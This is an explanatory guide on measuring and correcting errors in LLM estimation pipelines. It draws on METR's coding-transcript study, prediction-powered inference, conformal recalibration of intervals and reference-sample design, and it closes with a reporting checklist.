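### METR's estimate from coding transcripts

In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Seven of METR's technical staff had produced the transcripts in January. On these tasks, the staff worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI. METR calls this a soft upper bound on how much AI raised their productivity.

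The study improves on two of Anthropic's steps. METR calculated the time spent with AI from the transcripts by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message. This still misses work done elsewhere, but it uses a record instead of a model's guess. GPT-5 estimated the time without AI, with instructions to count failed or abandoned work as zero.

METR then compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by staff. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and most were longer. The log-scale correlation was 0.83. This isn't comparable with Claude's 0.46 on software tasks, because Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with tracked times rather than with other estimates. Even the developers' own estimates had a correlation of only 0.67 with the tracked times.

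An error of that size would greatly change Anthropic's figure. If its estimated times without AI were double the true times for every task, the 1.8 points would fall to about 1.0, and if they were triple, to about 0.6. METR's error range comes from a different model, a few people and one kind of work, so it can't serve as a margin of error for Anthropic's figure. But it shows that estimates can rank tasks well and still be too inaccurate for a national total.

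METR also found that AI leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight sets of code changes and judged that about three and a half wouldn't have existed without AI. Those sets made up about 47% of the time that AI had apparently replaced. Anthropic's estimate is less exposed to this problem because it weights tasks by their share of existing jobs rather than by how often people use Claude for them. The extra work would distort its result only if AI sped that work up by a different amount than the rest of the same task.

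## How should a pipeline be tested and its estimates corrected?

An analyst can detect a pipeline's shared error only by comparing its estimates with true values, which Anthropic's productivity study had only for software tasks. A better check uses a *reference sample*, a random subset of the target quantities whose true values the analyst obtains independently. With a few dozen such values, the analyst can see which errors are largest, correct an overall average, and widen intervals that are too narrow, though the values help much less with any single estimate.

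### Before the full run

The charity should first write down what it wants to estimate and how it will use the results. A worldwide average and a list of places for new clinics need different kinds of accuracy. In *Large Language Models*, a framework for economists, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) suggest testing whether researchers can describe how they would measure the quantity with unlimited time and money. For obesity, that would mean weighing and measuring a large random sample of adults in every country. If nobody can describe such a procedure, there is no true value to check the models against.

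The charity should then draw the reference sample at random from its full list, before looking at which true values are easy to find. One country's figures for different years probably share errors, so 60 figures from 60 countries are more informative than 60 figures from three. The charity can sample poor countries more heavily if it records each country's chance of selection and adjusts for it later.

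The charity should next run a crossed pilot on the reference quantities. It should save each full reply with the date and model version, and log the reason whenever a call yields no number, since missing answers to hard questions can make a model look more accurate than it is.

If the charity tries 20 prompts on the reference sample and keeps the best, that prompt's error will probably be larger on the rest of the list than on the sample. The charity should therefore choose prompts using a separate set of known quantities.

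### An invented pilot

Suppose a labour ministry wants to know how many hours each of 1,000 work tasks takes. It picks 60 tasks at random and has workers time them. Five models then estimate the time for each of these tasks, running each of four prompts three times, which makes 3,600 calls. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The ministry takes logarithms because errors in times tend to be proportional to the times themselves. On this scale, an error of 0.1 means about 10%, whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours. It then subtracts the true value from every reply and fits a mixed model to the errors. This removes the real differences between tasks, so anything the replies about one task still have in common is shared error.

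The table shows each estimated component and how much of it remains after averaging all 60 replies per task and then averaging the logarithms over all 1,000 tasks.

| Source of error | One call | Average of 60 calls for one task | Mean of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common bias, squared | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Shared error specific to a task | 0.060 | 0.0600 | 0.0001 |
| Task by model | 0.040 | 0.0080 | 0.0000 |
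| Model | 0.010 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Task by prompt | 0.008 | 0.0020 | 0.0000 |
| Prompt | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Run | 0.020 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Mean squared error | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.0126 |

A single call is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.47, and the average of 60 calls by a factor of 1.33. About 84% of the mean squared error that remains for one task is shared across calls, so more calls can't remove it. For the mean of 1,000 tasks, about 80% of the mean squared error is common bias.

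The estimates of these components are uncertain. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the task-specific shared error runs from about 0.04 to 0.09. The model component, estimated at 0.010 from only five models, could easily be several times larger.

### Where to spend the budget

The ministry can use these components to compare designs before it pays for the full run.

| Design for each task | Calls | Mean squared error |
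|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, one run | 1 | 0.150 |
| One model, one prompt, five runs | 5 | 0.134 |
| One model, four prompts, one run | 4 | 0.128 |
| Five models, one prompt, one run | 5 | 0.094 |
| Five models, rotating through the four prompts | 5 | 0.087 |
| Five models, each with four prompts | 20 | 0.084 |
| The same, with three runs | 60 | 0.083 |

Five calls get most of the benefit if each goes to a different model and the prompts rotate. Going from 20 calls to 60 triples the cost and achieves almost nothing. (The calculation assumes that no prompt works especially well or badly with a particular model. If some do, the 20-call design has a larger advantage.)

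The money may be better spent on obtaining true values than on more runs. Suppose a call costs one cent and timing a task costs $40. For $400, the ministry can either raise the number of runs from one to three for all 1,000 tasks or time ten more tasks. If it uses the timed tasks to correct the overall mean, timing ten more reduces the mean squared error about 16 times as much as adding the runs.

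Returns also diminish quickly in real pilots. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing used estimated components to compare 360 designs for the safety ratings. Three prompts and three judges, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% compared with one prompt and one judge, but needed nine times as many model calls. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the one-prompt, one-judge design. On the MMLU exam, a design that asked each question three times with a single prompt had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design based on a pilot.

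Messing advises against applying such results mechanically, because they depend on which prompts and models the pilot included. A pilot with three similar models would make adding models look less useful than it is.

### Correcting an average

Suppose the charity's models give an average obesity rate of 24% across 190 countries. In a random reference sample of 40 of those countries, the models' estimates average 23% and the true rates average 26%, so the estimates are 3 points too low on average. The obvious correction is to add 3 points to the overall average, which gives 27%.

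Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method that also covers medians and regressions. For an average, the formula is:

corrected mean = models' mean over the full list − mean of (model estimate − true value) in the reference sample

For the charity, the corrected estimate is 24 − (23 − 26) = 27. The method needs no assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is, but the reference sample must be representative of the list. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name *difference estimator*.

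The margin of error depends on how much the models' errors vary. If those errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, the corrected average has a 95% margin of about ±1.7 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 40 true rates alone would give an average of 26% with a margin of ±2.8 points, so using the models makes the result more precise even though they are biased. Both margins account for the sample containing about a fifth of all the countries.

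In the invented ministry example, correcting the estimates with the 60 timed tasks would reduce the mean squared error of the overall mean from 0.0126 to about 0.0011. The typical error would fall from about 12% to 3%.

### When the models know too little

If the models' errors vary more than the true rates do, the correction makes the average less precise than the reference sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the models an adjustable weight, λ:

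corrected mean = true mean in the sample + λ × (models' mean over the full list − models' mean in the sample)

For the charity, this is 26 + λ × (24 − 23). The models' estimates average 1 point higher over the full list than in the sample, which suggests that the sample contained countries with slightly lower obesity rates than the full list. The charity gets 27% if it applies the whole adjustment (λ = 1) and 26% if it ignores the models (λ = 0). The best λ for a long list is the covariance between the estimates and the true values, divided by the variance of the estimates.

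*PPI++* describes its intervals as always improving on those from the true values alone, which holds for large samples. The charity, however, has to estimate λ from the same few countries that it uses for the correction. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works out when the estimated λ does more harm than good. If the data follow a bell curve and the list is very long, the method helps only if the correlation between estimates and true values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the size of the reference sample. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 countries and 0.16 for 40.

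They also found that using the same countries to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small. The charity can avoid this by choosing λ on one half of the sample, correcting with the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This raises the threshold to 0.35 for 20 countries and 0.24 for 40.

Above the threshold, the benefit grows with the square of the correlation. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), a correlation of 0.8 reduces the number of true values needed by about 64%, and a correlation of 0.5 by about 25%. To estimate an average to within 2 points when true values have a standard deviation of 10, a researcher with a long list would need about 96 true values without a model, 72 with a model whose correlation is 0.5, and 35 with one whose correlation is 0.8. A constant bias does not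 change the benefit, so a model that is always 20 points too high can save as much work as an unbiased one.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a large saving. Suppose a hospital uses a model to mark the patient notes that describe obesity, and the model is right for 90% of the notes that do and 90% of those that don't. If half of all notes describe obesity, Chen and colleagues' formula implies a saving of 64%. If only a tenth do, half of the notes the model marks are marked wrongly, and the saving falls to 39%.

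For a comparison between two groups, the relevant correlation is between the estimated and true differences. A model might predict each country's rates for women and men well but predict poorly which countries have the largest gaps between them. Its predictions would then be of little help in estimating the average gap.

### Correcting comparisons and regressions

The charity might also want to know how obesity changes with national income. If the models' errors vary with income, adding 3 points everywhere won't correct the slope. Ludwig and colleagues recommend running the regression on the models' estimates and again on the errors in the reference sample, then subtracting the second slope from the first. Suppose that for each extra $10,000 of income, the estimates rise by 2 points and the errors fall by 1 point. The corrected slope is 2 − (−1) = 3 points per $10,000.

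They tested this on descriptions of bills from the US Congress whose topics trained people had already labeled. In each simulation, they drew 5,000 bills, had a language model label them all, and revealed the human labels for 250. Regressions on the model's labels alone were often badly biased. The corrected regressions were approximately unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the target value about 95% of the time. They were also more accurate on average than regressions on the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

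Without true values, the choice of model and prompt can determine the conclusion. In another test, Ludwig and colleagues had five models, each with nine prompts, judge whether financial headlines were good or bad news, then related the labels to later stock returns. The estimated effects differed in size and even in sign. A researcher could easily try combinations until one gives the result they want. Correction greatly reduces this risk because every combination then estimates the same quantity, although some do so more precisely.

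*Design-based supervised learning* allows for unequal chances of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for researchers who analyse large collections of documents. First, a statistical model learns to predict the true values from the language model's answers and other information. Each item then gets an adjusted value for use in the analysis:

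adjusted value = prediction + (true value − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

Items outside the reference sample keep their prediction. Suppose the charity checks one in four poor countries, and one that it checks has a predicted rate of 20% and a true rate of 26%. Its adjusted value is 20 + 6 ÷ 0.25 = 44%. This is far too high for that country alone, but the 18 points above its true rate account for the errors in three similar countries that the charity didn't check. If those three stay at 20%, the four adjusted values average 26%.

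The charity can therefore check more of the countries where its models disagree, as long as every country has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The correction matters even when models are accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time.

### A test with 100 human answers

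*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, July 2026) applied these corrections to simulated respondents. Four small language models simulated answers to three questions from US surveys, about food eaten in the past day, living standards compared with one's parents, and the political neutrality of Supreme Court justices. The researchers used 100 real answers to correct each average. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

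| How the models produced answers | Uncorrected | Corrected with λ = 1 | Corrected with estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Extra training on other survey data | 86.2 | 19.1 | 3.5 |
| Prompt with demographic details | 55.6 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 50.8 | 9.3 | 5.4 |

The uncorrected simulations did worse on average than a crude baseline, which reused the previous day's diet or picked answers at random and had an error of 24.1%.

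However, most of the improvement came from the real answers. The estimated λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the models had little influence on the corrected figures. A random sample of 100 people would have been unbiased without any model. The models added precision, equivalent to adding between 1 and 14 people to the sample. With λ fixed at 1, they made the estimates less precise than those based on the human answers alone.

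A gain of 14 people implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between simulated and real answers. Differences between countries may be easier to predict than differences between individuals, in which case the charity would gain more. It can check this by calculating the correlation in its own reference sample.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 real answers about diet between training the model and correcting its results. The error was smallest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. They warn that the best split will vary with the data.

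Correcting the overall average reduced the error for six of the seven groups examined, including men, whose error fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. If the charity wants to publish separate averages for women and men, or for each region, it should correct each average with reference values from that group.

### Widening the intervals

*Conformal recalibration* uses the reference sample to calculate how much wider the models' intervals need to be. Epstein and colleagues score each interval by how far the true value lies outside it. If the interval is 25 to 29% and the true rate is 34%, the score is 5. If the true value is inside the interval, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end.

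The charity would sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at this position, rounded up:

position = confidence level × (number of reference values + 1)

With 60 reference values and 95% intervals, this is 0.95 × 61 = 57.95, so the charity takes the 58th score. If that score is 8, it extends every interval by 8 points at each end, and 25 to 29% becomes 17 to 37%. The new intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time on average if the reference quantities and the rest are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Choosing the reference quantities at random from the list ensures this.

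The method requires at least 19 reference values for 95% intervals and 99 for 99% intervals. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list. Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions for calibration and another 500 for testing. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average before recalibration and close to 99% of the time afterwards. A score that penalises both wide intervals and misses improved by 59% for the 99% intervals, so the wider intervals were also more useful.

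Hobor and colleagues used a version that suits quantities of very different sizes. They divided the distance between each estimate and the true value by the width of the model's interval, then chose one ratio and stretched every country's interval in proportion to its original width. With a ratio of 1.5, an estimate of 27% with an interval of 24 to 30%, which is 6 points wide, gets a new interval of 27 ± 9, or 18 to 36%.

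Calibration used 30% of the answers and testing used the other 70%, separately for each model, effort setting and dataset. For most of these combinations, recalibration raised interval coverage from 9–44% to nearly 95%. But each dataset had only 100 questions, which left at most 30 for calibration. With 30 values, the formula selects the largest ratio, so the width of every new interval depends on one very bad estimate.

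The 95% is also an average over the whole list, so the new intervals might contain the true rate for 99% of rich countries and only 85% of poor ones. The charity should check coverage by income group, and recalibrate each group separately if it has enough reference values in each.

### What a reference sample can't fix

The easiest countries to check are probably those where the models do best. Suppose only a third of countries have a recent survey with measured weights, and the models' estimates are 1 point too low in those countries and 5 points too low elsewhere. The average error across all countries is about 3.7 points, but a correction based on the surveyed countries would add only 1 point. The charity should therefore try to get a value for every country it draws, even if that means paying for a small survey. If it can't find values for 10 of the 40 countries, and the models' average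 error in those 10 could be as large as 15 points in either direction, the correction is uncertain by almost 4 points.

Reference values also contain errors. If they are 3 points too low because they rely on self-reported weights, the corrected average will also be 3 points too low. Random errors in the reference values make the models look less accurate than they are. If the ministry's timings were typically off by 10%, those errors would account for about 0.010 of the 0.060 that the pilot attributed to the models' task-specific error.

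Models may also have memorised published values. In the first version of their paper, Ludwig and colleagues found that GPT-4o could apparently reproduce the exact text of many financial headlines and congressional bills. Testing how well a model predicts outcomes it hasn't seen requires *no training leakage*, meaning no overlap between its training data and the test data. Telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is not a reliable substitute.

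Memorisation does less harm when correcting an average. A random reference sample contains memorised and unfamiliar countries in about the same proportions as the full list, so its average error is still a good estimate of the average error across the list. But if the charity can check only published rates, it will measure how well the models recall those rates and underestimate their errors for other countries.

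Finally, correcting the average doesn't correct each estimate. In the ministry's pilot, removing the common bias reduces the typical error for a single task only from a factor of 1.33 to 1.31, because most of the error differs from task to task. Adding 3 percentage points to every country's estimated obesity rate would make some estimates worse. If the models' estimates are too close to the middle, a line fitted to the reference sample can be used to spread them out again. To correct an error specific to Peru, the charity needs better information about Peru.

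### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes estimates from such a pipeline should report:

- the exact definition of each target quantity, the full list, and what the estimates are for
- the models and their versions, every prompt, the settings, the number of runs, and the dates
- the share of calls that gave no number, by reason, model and group, and what replaced the missing answers
- how the reference sample was drawn, where its true values came from, and how many could not be found
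- the average and typical error in the reference sample, overall and for important groups, next to those of a simple guess such as the regional average
- the variance due to models, prompts, runs and their interactions, and the shared error that remains
- the rule for combining replies, and the main results before and after correction
- how often the stated intervals contained the true value, before and after recalibration
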